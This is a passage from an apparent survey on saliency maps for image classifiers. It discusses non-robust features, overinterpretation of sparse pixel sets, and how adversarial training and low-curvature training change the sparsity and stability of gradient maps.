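The localisation error depends heavily on which layer the maps are built from. Moving back by one convolutional layer raised it from 38.2% to 49.2%, even though the classifier and the size of the maps stayed the same. Phang and colleagues later found a similar preference for late layers in trained mask networks. Late layers respond more to whole objects, which makes them good for outlining objects, but a good outline doesn't show what decided a particular classification.

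Du and colleagues also tested their method on an adversarial example. The classifier had identified a trailer truck with 95.8% confidence, but after an invisible change to the image it predicted "container ship" with 48.0% confidence. The mask for "trailer truck" still covered the truck, which they considered a sign of robustness. This mask is useful for locating the truck, but it doesn't show why the change made the classifier predict "container ship".

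## The case that artefacts show what the model uses

If a pattern changes the classifier's score, an explanation that leaves it out is incomplete, however sensible it looks. Suppose a classifier recognises boats partly by a texture in the sky, and a smooth map highlights only the hull. The viewer will expect the classifier to recognise the same boat in front of a harbour wall, but it may fail. A speckled map with bright pixels in the sky would have given some warning. The objection to smoothing and filtering is that they favour explanations that match what people already expect.

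Fong and Vedaldi conceded that artefacts explain part of the network's behaviour. This concession matters more if the same patterns also help the classifier on ordinary photographs. Two groups at MIT published evidence in 2019 and 2020 that they do.

### Patterns that predict the class but that nobody can see

Training adjusts a classifier only to make it more accurate, so the classifier comes to use anything in the images that predicts the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that training doesn't favour a tail or a pair of ears over other features that predict the label equally well. They attribute adversarial examples to "non-robust features", meaning patterns that predict the class well but that a tiny change to the image can reverse.

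In their definition, a feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the dataset. The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

and robustly useful if it still predicts the class after the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

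A made-up example shows how a feature can be useful without being robust. Each picture has 10,000 pixels, half of them marked "plus" at random and the other half "minus". In pictures of class A, the plus pixels are 0.002 brighter than average and the minus pixels 0.002 darker. In class B, the pattern is reversed. Every pixel also has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, fifty times larger than the pattern, so nobody could see the difference. But adding up the plus pixels and subtracting the minus pixels gives a total that averages +20 for class A and −20 for class B, with a standard deviation of 10. The sign of the total gives the right class for about 97.7% of pictures. Shifting every pixel by 0.004, about 1/255, against the pattern moves the total by 40 and turns a typical A into a typical B. In the notation above, E[y · f(x)] is 0.89 before the shift and −0.89 after it.

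### Training on mislabelled photographs

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. For every training photograph, they then chose a wrong class, searched for a small change that made the network assign that class, and stored the altered photograph under the wrong label. They limited the length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared values) to 0.5, which is typically about 2 brightness levels out of 255 when spread over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture. They made one version of the dataset with wrong classes drawn at random and another with the next class in the list, so that every dog was labelled "frog" and every deer "dog".

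A new network trained only on the mislabelled photographs classified 63.3% of untouched test photographs correctly when the training labels were random and 43.7% when they were shifted. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

The dataset with shifted labels is the better test. Its images labelled "dog" look like deer to a person, so a network that relied on what people can see would get nearly every test photograph wrong. A network trained on this dataset can recognise a real dog only through the faint pattern that the search added to the deer. The pattern that fools the first network on a deer must therefore resemble something in real photographs of dogs.

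With random labels, some of the accuracy may have another source, because the search may also add faint traces of visible dog features. *Robust Feature Leakage*, a 2019 comment by Gabriel Goh, showed that such leakage can occur. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and describe the resulting accuracy as small. They rely on the shifted labels, where the visible features of the original animal point to the wrong answer.

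They also repeated the experiment with photographs altered against an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained to resist small changes. The new network then got only 5.8% of the test photographs right and gave 65.5% of them the shifted label, so it had learned what a person would have learned from the altered photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues conclude from this that methods that impose human expectations on an explanation, such as SmoothGrad, hide features that are predictive for the classifier. They argue that as long as a classifier relies on such features, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people.

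The experiment is much better evidence for the existence of useful invisible patterns than for any claim about how heavily a normal classifier relies on them. The search strengthens the pattern until the first network confidently labels the deer a dog, so the pattern is probably much stronger in the altered deer photograph than in a real photograph of a dog. A network trained on the altered photographs may learn the pattern, while the same kind of network trained on ordinary photographs may still depend mainly on ears and tails.

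### Patterns that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no such information. He searched for changes that fool one ResNet18 while ten others, trained from different random starting points, keep giving the correct answer. The quantity to minimise is

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L is the training error, f the network under attack, t the wrong class, y the correct one and fᵢ the ten other networks. With changes of at most 8/255 per value, this search succeeded on the chosen network 98.6% of the time. Only 0.8% of the altered photographs made a freshly trained network give the same wrong answer, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary search.

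He then repeated the training on shifted labels. The table shows how often the new network assigned test photographs the correct label and how often it assigned them the shifted label. The top row is the original 2019 result with ResNet-50, and the rest are Nakkiran's with ResNet-18.

| How the altered photographs were made | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, length up to 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
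| Ordinary search, length up to 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Search that spares other networks, length up to 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary search, up to 8/255 per value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Search that spares other networks, up to 8/255 per value | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on his examples learned the visible content and ignored the added patterns. The visible content also outweighed the patterns with an ordinary search when the limit applied to each value separately, so the strength of the 2019 result depends on the details of the search.

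Nakkiran also made a dataset in which no useful invisible pattern can exist. Every picture is either all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule based on brightness would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer for almost every test picture. Training for only one pass through the data gave a robust classifier. The fragile patterns came from memorising the wrong labels, and a map that highlighted them would describe this classifier correctly but contain no information about black and white pictures.

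Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also noted that the examples that fail to transfer to other networks are the same ones that networks learn nothing useful from. Their theory predicts this, because networks trained on the same data should learn the same useful features.

This reply leaves a practical problem for saliency maps. Nakkiran pictures the gradient as having a part that runs along the image manifold, such as making a dog photograph bluer to turn it into an aeroplane, and a random part that leads off it. Neither a plain gradient map nor an unrestricted mask search separates the two. Comparing several independently trained networks would help to find evidence about the class, but the result would not explain any one network, as with Phang and colleagues' pool of classifiers.

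### Learning from another network's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the added patterns were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, to a test accuracy of 63.1%. He then labelled the 50,000 training photographs with this network's predictions and kept only the 18,768 it had misclassified. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs, all with wrong labels, classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly.

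In another experiment, Wallace used a network trained to recognise handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels recognised 91.04% of real digits. He concluded that mislabelled data can transfer information from the network that produced the labels to a new one, a process called distillation.

The reply was that such copying supports the original claim. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green with frogs, and a new network can learn the association from that mistake. The association helps on the test photographs only because frogs do appear on green backgrounds. Similarly, a new network that copies the first network's response to faint patterns would classify untouched photographs no better unless the patterns were informative there. Nakkiran's examples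 also carry labels that agree with the first network's answers, and training on them does not reproduce that network.

This answers the objection to the main result, but Wallace's experiments limit what one can infer from such training. The new network learned about digits from clothing pictures that contain no digits. A network's success after training on a set of images therefore doesn't prove that the images contain the relevant evidence in any ordinary sense. The same problem affects the pixel experiments described below.

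Later work has mostly refined the 2019 account. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) agrees that the features are not just overfitting, because they help predict labels on natural data. It suggests that people may miss them because they lack the acuity or cannot take in fine detail spread over a whole image. It also describes an experiment in which people guessed, well above chance, what label a computer would give to most of the adversarial images they saw, so the patterns are not always meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust and non-robust features are entangled, which would make it hard for any filter to remove one kind and keep the other.

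*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) still uses the 2019 definitions, adapted to more than two classes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) gives a rival explanation in its title. Superposition means that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, so the features overlap. If this overlap causes adversarial examples, a pattern could change the class score by interfering with a stored feature, without being evidence for the class.

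### A few dozen pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels in a photograph that keeps the classifier confident when the average colour of the dataset replaces all the others. Because the pixels they kept were already in the photograph, their method avoids an objection to adversarial examples, which add patterns to a photograph, that such patterns never occur in practice.

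For CIFAR-10, they found these sets by backward selection. This method tries deleting each remaining pixel in turn, then permanently removes the one whose deletion lowers the classifier's confidence least. It repeats this until no pixels are left, then restores them in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold. This takes about 525,000 runs of the classifier for a picture of 1,024 pixels and would take about 4 billion for an ImageNet photograph of 89,401 pixels. For ImageNet, they therefore ranked the pixels by the gradient and removed 100 at a time.

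On CIFAR-10, the sets of pixels that kept the confidence at 99% or more averaged 22 to 26 pixels, or 2.2% to 2.5% of the picture, depending on the network. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the pixels on average for a confidence of 90%. The share varied by class, from 1.1% for bearskins to 40% for English foxhounds. Many of the pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

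Carter and colleagues also asked four people to classify 100 CIFAR-10 pictures reduced to 5% of their pixels. The participants got 19.2% right, compared with roughly 94% for people shown whole pictures. The networks classified the reduced pictures about as accurately as whole ones, and with slightly more confidence.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, and their conclusion about saliency methods is similar to the one from the mislabelled photographs. They conclude that if a classifier relies on such pixels, a faithful method "should output these nonsensical rationales", and that a method that favours what people expect to see may persuade users that the classifier works as intended.

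### Whether the pixels are evidence

A classifier trained on whole photographs can't be expected to work well on a few dots against a plain background. The CIFAR-10 networks did no better than guessing when given a random 5% of the pixels. To show that the selected pixels carry a real signal, Carter and colleagues reduced every training and test picture to its selected 5% and trained new networks on these alone. A new ResNet20 classified 92.49% of the reduced test pictures correctly, compared with 92.52% for a network trained and tested on whole pictures and 50.25% for one that used random pixels for both. The pixels selected by one kind of network also worked for training another, and the researchers concluded that they were valid signals regardless of architecture.

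A less striking explanation also fits their own results. The table shows each new network's accuracy, broken down by which network had selected the pixels.

| Network that selected the pixels | Its design's accuracy on whole pictures | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |

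The accuracy depends almost entirely on the network that selected the pixels. ResNet20 was more accurate with 51 pixels selected by ResNet18 (94.88%) than it is with whole pictures (92.52%). This is probably because ResNet18 had processed the whole test picture, and backward selection kept the pixels that supported its prediction. If ResNet18 classified a picture as a ship, backward selection might have kept scattered blue pixels, and ResNet20 would only have had to learn that scattered blue pixels mean "ship". The choice of pixels would then encode ResNet18's prediction, much as a single corner pixel encoded the answer in the VIBI method described earlier.

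Networks trained on whole pictures also did badly with pixels that another network had selected. A ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own reduced pictures correctly, but a second ResNet18 classified only 25.8% of them correctly. The new networks could classify such pictures because they had trained on 50,000 of them.

On ImageNet, a classifier can get most photographs right even when the pixels are chosen at random. Inception v3 got 71.4% of the validation photographs right after training on the selected 10% of pixels, and 64.5% with a random 10%. A tenth of an ImageNet photograph is nearly 9,000 pixels, enough to give a coarse impression of the whole scene. When Carter and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five guesses, random pixels did slightly better, at 85.4% compared with 83.7%.

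The position of the selected pixels can also be misleading. For ResNet20 they clustered along the bottom border, which Carter and colleagues traced to how the program broke ties between pixels that mattered equally little. When they broke ties at random, the cluster moved towards the centre. A set of pixels can also be sufficient without being necessary. The sky pixels in the traffic-light photograph are enough on their own for the classifier to predict "traffic light", but it may still recognise the traffic light in front of a brick wall. Testing this would require changing the sky and leaving the traffic light as it is.

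Some of their evidence does concern the network's performance on whole pictures. The sufficient sets were consistently smaller for pictures the network misclassified, even though its confidence in those answers was lower, which should have made the sets larger. This suggests that answers based on very few pixels are less reliable, whether or not those pixels mean anything to people.

### Learned evidence or a by-product of the architecture

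Muzellec and colleagues found fine detail in the gradient maps of an untrained ResNet50, so such detail is not by itself evidence of learning. The work on mislabelled photographs does not contradict this, because it concerns patterns that a search built up over 100 steps and does not measure how much of a single gradient consists of them.

Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues bears on whether the architecture causes the vulnerability. They rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training photographs so that, as far as possible, only the features used by an adversarially trained network still predicted the label. A network trained normally on the rebuilt photographs classified 85.4% of normal test photographs correctly, and 48.2% after an adversarial change of length 0.25. A network trained normally on the original photographs scored 95.3% and 4.5%. The results were the same with other architectures. If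 vulnerability came only from pooling or strided layers, changing the photographs should not have reduced it this much.

So a trained network's sensitivity to faint patterns has at least three possible sources: useful patterns in the data, memorised mistakes like those in the black and white squares, and the layout of the layers. Non-robust features also need not be high-frequency. A faint tint over the whole picture could be one, and a low-pass filter would leave it in place. Filtering the fine detail out of the changes in the mislabelled dataset and repeating the training would test whether the useful patterns depend on that detail. If accuracy on real photographs stayed near 43.7%, they would not, and filtering a gradient map would remove less evidence than critics of filtering fear. If accuracy collapsed, filtering the map would remove the patterns that the 2019 experiment discovered.

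### Two questions that an explanation may answer

Much of this disagreement comes from using "explanation" both for what can change the classifier's output on any possible arrangement of pixels and for what changes it on ordinary images. Fong and Vedaldi's definition separates the two. They treat an explanation as a rule that predicts how the classifier will respond to a set of inputs, and measure its faithfulness by how often the prediction is wrong over that set. The same rule can be accurate for photographs and useless for adversarial examples, or the reverse.

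Suppose a classifier's score is

score = a + 100b

where a is the length of a bird's beak and b is the strength of a faint texture. Across ordinary photographs, a has a standard deviation of 1 and b of 0.001, and the two are unrelated. The gradient for b is 100 times the gradient for a, and an attacker who adds just 0.05 of the texture raises the score by 5. But the texture accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the score from one ordinary photograph to another. A map meant for someone defending the classifier against attack should show the texture. A map meant for an ornithologist who wants to know how it tells birds apart can leave the texture out.

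If b instead has a standard deviation of 0.02, it accounts for 80% of the variation, and a map that omits it is wrong for the ornithologist too. The gradient is the same in both cases, so telling them apart also requires measuring how much the texture varies in real photographs. The mislabelled photographs are evidence that some faint patterns vary with the class in real images, and Nakkiran's examples show that others change the classifier's output without varying with the class. An artefact in a single map could be of either kind.

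Whether people can recognise a feature doesn't settle the matter either. Carter and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that had learned to look for rulers, which dermatologists place beside a mark when they already suspect cancer. A ruler is easy to see, and a smooth mask could cover it. If the clinic's camera had instead left a faint texture on the photographs of suspicious marks, the classifier could have made the same mistake, and a smooth mask over the skin would have hidden the mistake.

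## The case for changing how the classifier is trained

Smoothing a mask or filtering a gradient does not change the classifier. If a classifier has learned to rely on a faint texture left by a clinic's camera, it will keep making the same mistakes even if its saliency map looks cleaner. Mehrpanah and colleagues regard a speckled gradient as accurate, and add that ReLU networks sometimes base a prediction on individual pixels. On this view, the problem is the function the network has learned, and the remedy is to train a different one whose gradient people can read without a filter.

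### Training on the worst small change

The usual way to do this is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce the average error L on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the error on the worst slightly altered version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

δ is the change to the image x, y is the correct label, and ε, the budget, is the most that any pixel value may change. The inner maximisation searches for an adversarial example. In practice, the computer takes a small step in the direction of the sign of the error's gradient, cuts back any entry of δ that exceeds the budget, and repeats this about 20 to 40 times. It then updates the weights so that the network gives the altered image its correct label. The search starts again for each batch of images, so it targets the network's current weaknesses.

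This removes the benefit of using faint patterns. In the earlier example of plus and minus pixels, a budget of 0.004 is enough to reverse the pattern. A network that relied on the pattern would get nearly every altered training picture wrong, so it has to learn something else.

### Why robust classifiers have clearer maps

Researchers had noticed that the gradient maps of such networks look more like the photograph, though nobody had trained them for that. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explained this for a linear classifier with two classes, whose score is the product ⟨x, z⟩ of the image x and a list of weights z. They define robustness ρ as the length of the shortest change that alters the answer, which is

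ρ(x) = |⟨x, z⟩| / ‖z‖ = ‖x‖ · |cos(angle between x and z)|

The gradient of this score is z, so the classifier is most robust when its saliency map points in the same direction as the image. For an image of two pixels with values 3 and 4, weights of 4 and 3 give a robustness of 4.8, close to the maximum of 5. Weights of 4 and −2, which don't resemble the image, give only 0.9.

For deep networks, Etmann and colleagues could prove only that an approximation to the robustness is at most the alignment plus a term that comes from the biases, the constants a network adds in its layers. If that term is small, a robust network must have a saliency map that resembles the image. To test this, they trained 16 networks on MNIST and a series of ResNet50 networks on ImageNet with a penalty on large gradients. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, while on MNIST it rose and then levelled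 off.

They also warn against treating alignment as interpretability. The black background of an MNIST digit has the value 0, so it adds nothing to the product whatever the map shows there, even if the absence of a stroke distinguishes two digits. A map can also resemble the photograph without explaining anything. The edge picture that Elliott and colleagues used as a baseline resembles the photograph but is made without using the classifier.

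### Where the sparsity comes from

The maps also become sparser, meaning that fewer pixels hold most of the total importance. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, traced this to the shape of the budget. For a small change δ, the error rises by about the sum of δᵢgᵢ, where g is the gradient of the error. The worst permitted change moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the sign of gᵢ, as in the attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, so the error rises by

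ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …) = ε‖g‖₁

Adversarial training is therefore roughly ordinary training with a penalty on the sum of the gradient's absolute values, known as its ℓ1 norm.

Such a penalty tends to produce zeros. Suppose pixel A differs between two classes by 1 and pixel B by 0.1, and a linear classifier needs a score difference of 1. A weight of 1 on A is enough. Reducing that weight by any amount would require adding ten times as much weight to B, so the smallest sum of absolute weights leaves B at exactly 0. A penalty on squared weights would instead give about 0.99 for A and 0.099 for B, because small weights add very little to the penalty once squared, and B would remain faintly visible in the map.

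Gong and colleagues' argument is an approximation for small budgets. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a related theorem for two-layer ReLU networks that separate two classes:

f(x) = b₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Training minimises the sum of three terms. They are the ordinary error, the average distance by which the worst permitted change moves the score towards the wrong class, and λ times half the sum of the squared weights. The theorem describes what happens as the numbers of training images n and neurons m grow while ε and λ shrink at matching rates. One permitted choice is m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3), which gives a budget of 0.1 for 1,000 images and 0.01 for a million. Some subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected error. Among all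 classifiers that share this error, the limit has the smallest value of

∫ ‖∇f(x)‖₁ dμ(x) + α[f]

Here μ is the distribution of the images, α is the limit of λ/ε, and [f] measures how large the weights must be to represent f. When classifiers are equally good, adversarial training favours those whose gradients have a small ℓ1 norm.

Lunk and colleagues show such a tie with points in a square. In the middle of the square, both labels are equally likely at every point, so any boundary there is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a ragged boundary around individual training points. Adversarial training produced long horizontal and vertical stretches. Along a vertical stretch, the score depends only on the horizontal coordinate, so the vertical component of the gradient is zero. When they limited the overall length of the adversarial change instead of the change in each coordinate, the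 boundary ran diagonally and both components were nonzero.

The proof does not cover deep networks, and its objective matches standard adversarial training only for particular measures of error. But the experiments with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet were consistent with the proof. The gradients became sparser as the budget grew, even at budgets that hardly reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a budget on the overall length made the gradients smaller but not sparser, and weight decay alone had little effect. These controls are good evidence that the ℓ1 penalty causes the sparsity.

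The word "sparse" can mislead, however. For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, Lunk and colleagues report Hoyer sparsity, which is 0 when all entries of the gradient have the same size and 1 when only one differs from zero:

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Here d is the number of entries and ‖g‖₂ is the gradient's length. The score was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the theorem. A list of 3,072 random numbers drawn from a bell curve scores about 0.21, so the last two methods give sparser maps than ordinary training does, but the maps are only about as sparse as noise. In the ImageNet network, too, most entries were close to zero and very few were exactly zero.

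### Curvature and unstable maps

Sarpong and Commey note in their survey that an imperceptible change to an image can alter its saliency map almost arbitrarily while barely affecting the prediction. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, attribute this to curvature. The images that get the same score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at any image is perpendicular to this surface. The more sharply this surface bends, the more a short move along it turns the gradient, which changes the saliency map although the score stays the same.

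In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues replace the ReLU function with softplus, which rounds off its corner:

softplus(t) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βt))

Going from t = −0.01 to t = 0.01 takes the ReLU's slope from 0 to 1. With β = 100, the softplus slope goes from about 0.27 to 0.73, and with β = 1 it goes from 0.4975 to 0.5025. For a whole network with softplus, they prove that

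‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ β · C · d(p, q)

where h is the gradient scaled to a length of 1, p and q are nearby images with the same score, d is the distance between them along the surface, and C depends on the weights. Halving β halves the bound.

Their remedy needs no retraining. The ReLU network still makes the prediction, but they compute the map from a copy in which softplus, with β around 1, replaces every ReLU. When images had been altered to change their maps, this method recovered the original maps. For a network with one layer, they prove that it gives the same result as SmoothGrad with infinitely many samples and a particular kind of noise. On deeper networks the two methods give similar-looking maps, but softplus needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad needs 10 to 50. The drawback of using softplus is that the map comes from a slightly different function than the prediction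 does.

Training the classifier to have low curvature avoids that mismatch. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) combines softplus with β = 10, weight decay and a penalty on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how fast the gradient changes. Stronger penalties made the maps more similar before and after random changes to the image. The size of the Hessian is an imperfect measure of curvature, because multiplying a score by 0.1 shrinks its second derivatives tenfold while the gradient's direction changes as fast as before. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore divides the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient. It reports steadier gradients with no loss of accuracy on the training data.

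### Adding a filter inside the network

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, bring the work on adversarial training and the work on curvature together. They start from a single-layer model f(x) = H(w · x), where H is a smooth activation function, and derive the bound

‖map(x′) − map(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x′ − x‖

For softplus the largest value of H″ is β/4, so this bound also grows with β. But the model is too simple to explain much, so the case for the method depends on the experiments. Every map the model produces is a multiple of the same weights w, so changing the image can make the map brighter or dimmer but cannot move its highlights to other pixels.

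Bhusal and colleagues trained three kinds of network on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. One had ordinary training and another had adversarial training. The last had adversarial training and an extra block after its first group of layers, which changes that group's activations A to

A + Conv(Gaussian(A))

The Gaussian filter blurs each activation map with a window of 3 by 3 cells, and Conv is a learned step that mixes the blurred maps. The block adds the blurred copy to the original, which weakens fine detail relative to the rest without erasing it. For example, blurring a row of activations with values 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 0.5 throughout, and adding this to the original gives 1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5. Neighbouring values still differ by 1, but the average has doubled from 0.5 to 1.

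They measured stability in two ways. For input-side stability, they added noise that did not change the predicted class and compared the maps before and after. Ordinary networks did worst at this, adversarially trained ones did better, and those with the smoothing block did best. For output-side stability, they used relative output stability (ROS), the largest value among nearby images with the same predicted class of

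(relative change in the map) / (change in the logits)

The table gives the results for plain gradient maps. A lower ROS is better. The Gini index measures sparsity from 0 to 1. ROAD removes the highest-ranked pixels, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from their neighbours and measures how much the prediction degrades, so a higher value is better.

| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gini | ROS | ROAD |
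|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, with smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
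| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, with smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training raised ROS on every dataset, which Bhusal and colleagues take to mean that the maps can change even when the logits hardly do. With a Gaussian filter, the smoothing block reversed over half of the rise on Fashion-MNIST and most of it on ImageNette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training still had the lowest ROS on every dataset in this comparison. Other filters sometimes lowered ROS further. On ImageNette, a simple average or median filter brought it down to about 2.5, below the value for ordinary training.

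ROS can rise even when the map changes less, because it divides the change in the map by the change in the logits. Suppose some noise changes an ordinary network's map by 50% and its logits by 0.5, a ratio of 1. After adversarial training, which aims to keep the output steady, the same noise might change the map by 20% and the logits by 0.1, a ratio of 2. ROS also divides the change at each pixel by the pixel's original value, so it can rise sharply when many values are close to zero, as they are in a sparse map. The trade-off that Bhusal and colleagues describe may therefore come partly from the metric.

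It is also unclear how much the block would achieve by itself, since every network that had it was adversarially trained as well.

People rated the smoothed network's maps highest. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision the maps for 20 pictures from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, without telling them which network had produced which map. The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. Their trust in the classification averaged 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. In side-by-side comparisons, 58% found the smoothed network's map the easiest to understand.

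One student praised a map because it "better matches the object", the kind of judgement Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to keep out of tests of faithfulness. On these two datasets, the networks the students trusted more also make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures.

### The price in accuracy

The accuracy losses in the table are large, but other experiments found smaller ones. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bhusal and colleagues used a budget of 0.1, about 25 brightness levels out of 255, which is far more than an invisible change needs. On ImageNette they used a budget of a single level, yet accuracy still fell by 25.5 points and the network resisted few attacks. Gong and colleagues had much milder results on ImageNette with a different network, EfficientNet, whose accuracy rose slightly at their smallest budget. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) trains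 a classifier both to label images correctly and to keep its map steady under small changes, and reports little effect on accuracy.

### Explaining a different classifier

Retraining produces a new classifier, whose map does not explain the old one. If a hospital already uses a classifier that relies on a faint texture, the clean map of an adversarially trained replacement will not show this. It may even hide the problem, because the replacement was trained not to use such textures. A robust classifier can still help make counterfactual images for another classifier, as a later section describes.

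If the hospital switches to the new classifier, the objection no longer applies, because the map and the prediction come from the same function. This is an advantage over filtering a gradient or computing it with softplus. The training also addresses the case that smooth masks cannot handle, in which a texture too faint to see affects a diagnosis. However, adversarial training does not teach the classifier to ignore a ruler beside the skin, because no small change to the pixels removes the ruler.

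### Sparse maps and true maps

Gong and colleagues found on ImageNette that sparser maps are not always better. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training at three budgets. Their DiffROAR score compares how well one can predict the class after removing the map's lowest-ranked pixels with how well one can predict it after removing the highest-ranked. The score is higher when the map ranks informative pixels highest.

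| Training | Accuracy | Gini | DiffROAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 46.5% | 1.81% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.01 | 90.5% | 56.7% | 2.95% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.05 | 84.1% | 62.0% | 2.12% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.10 | 78.9% | 65.5% | 1.97% |

A small perturbation budget improved every measure. With larger budgets, the maps kept getting sparser, but the DiffROAR score fell almost to its starting value. DiffROAR tests whether the highlighted pixels predict the class, which is not quite the same as whether the classifier used them. A rising Gini index shows that the maps are getting sparser, and is clearly not a substitute for testing either of these.

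Their test on artificial pictures suggests that a variant of adversarial training can remove weaker information from saliency maps. Each picture has a region that shows where the object is and a smaller one with the features that distinguish its class. When only the distinguishing features counted as correct, the variant raised the share of highlighted pixels that were correct from 16% to 31%. When the scoring also took the object's location into account, it did worse than ordinary training on this measure, because its maps left out much of the weaker information.

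A further difficulty follows from Lunk and colleagues' theory, in which the ℓ1 penalty favours classifiers whose output changes mainly near the boundary between the classes and whose gradient is zero at many images. A confidently classified photograph could then have an almost blank map. This would not mean that its pixels are irrelevant, since in Sundararajan and colleagues' one-variable example the gradient was zero even though the input mattered. Viewers may not notice that the map is almost blank, because software usually stretches the values to the full range from dark to bright before displaying them.

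A clean map also may not be specific to the class. For a photograph of a hummingbird, Lunk and colleagues also computed maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball". These maps were unstructured noise when the classifier was trained in the ordinary way, but adversarial training made them sparse and structured, much like the map for the correct class. Someone who saw only the "goldfish" map could easily mistake it for evidence of a goldfish.

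Training can even make a saliency map agree more closely with where people look. Gong and colleagues used records of where bird experts had looked in photographs, and penalised a network's gradient more heavily in places the experts had ignored. At the strongest setting, the overlap between the top 5% of the map and the top 5% of the gaze record rose from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. The penalty makes the network's score less sensitive to tiny changes outside the areas the experts looked at, but it does not stop the network from using the branch or the water behind the bird. Testing whether the network uses them would require replacing them altogether.

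## The case for editing images in a learned latent space

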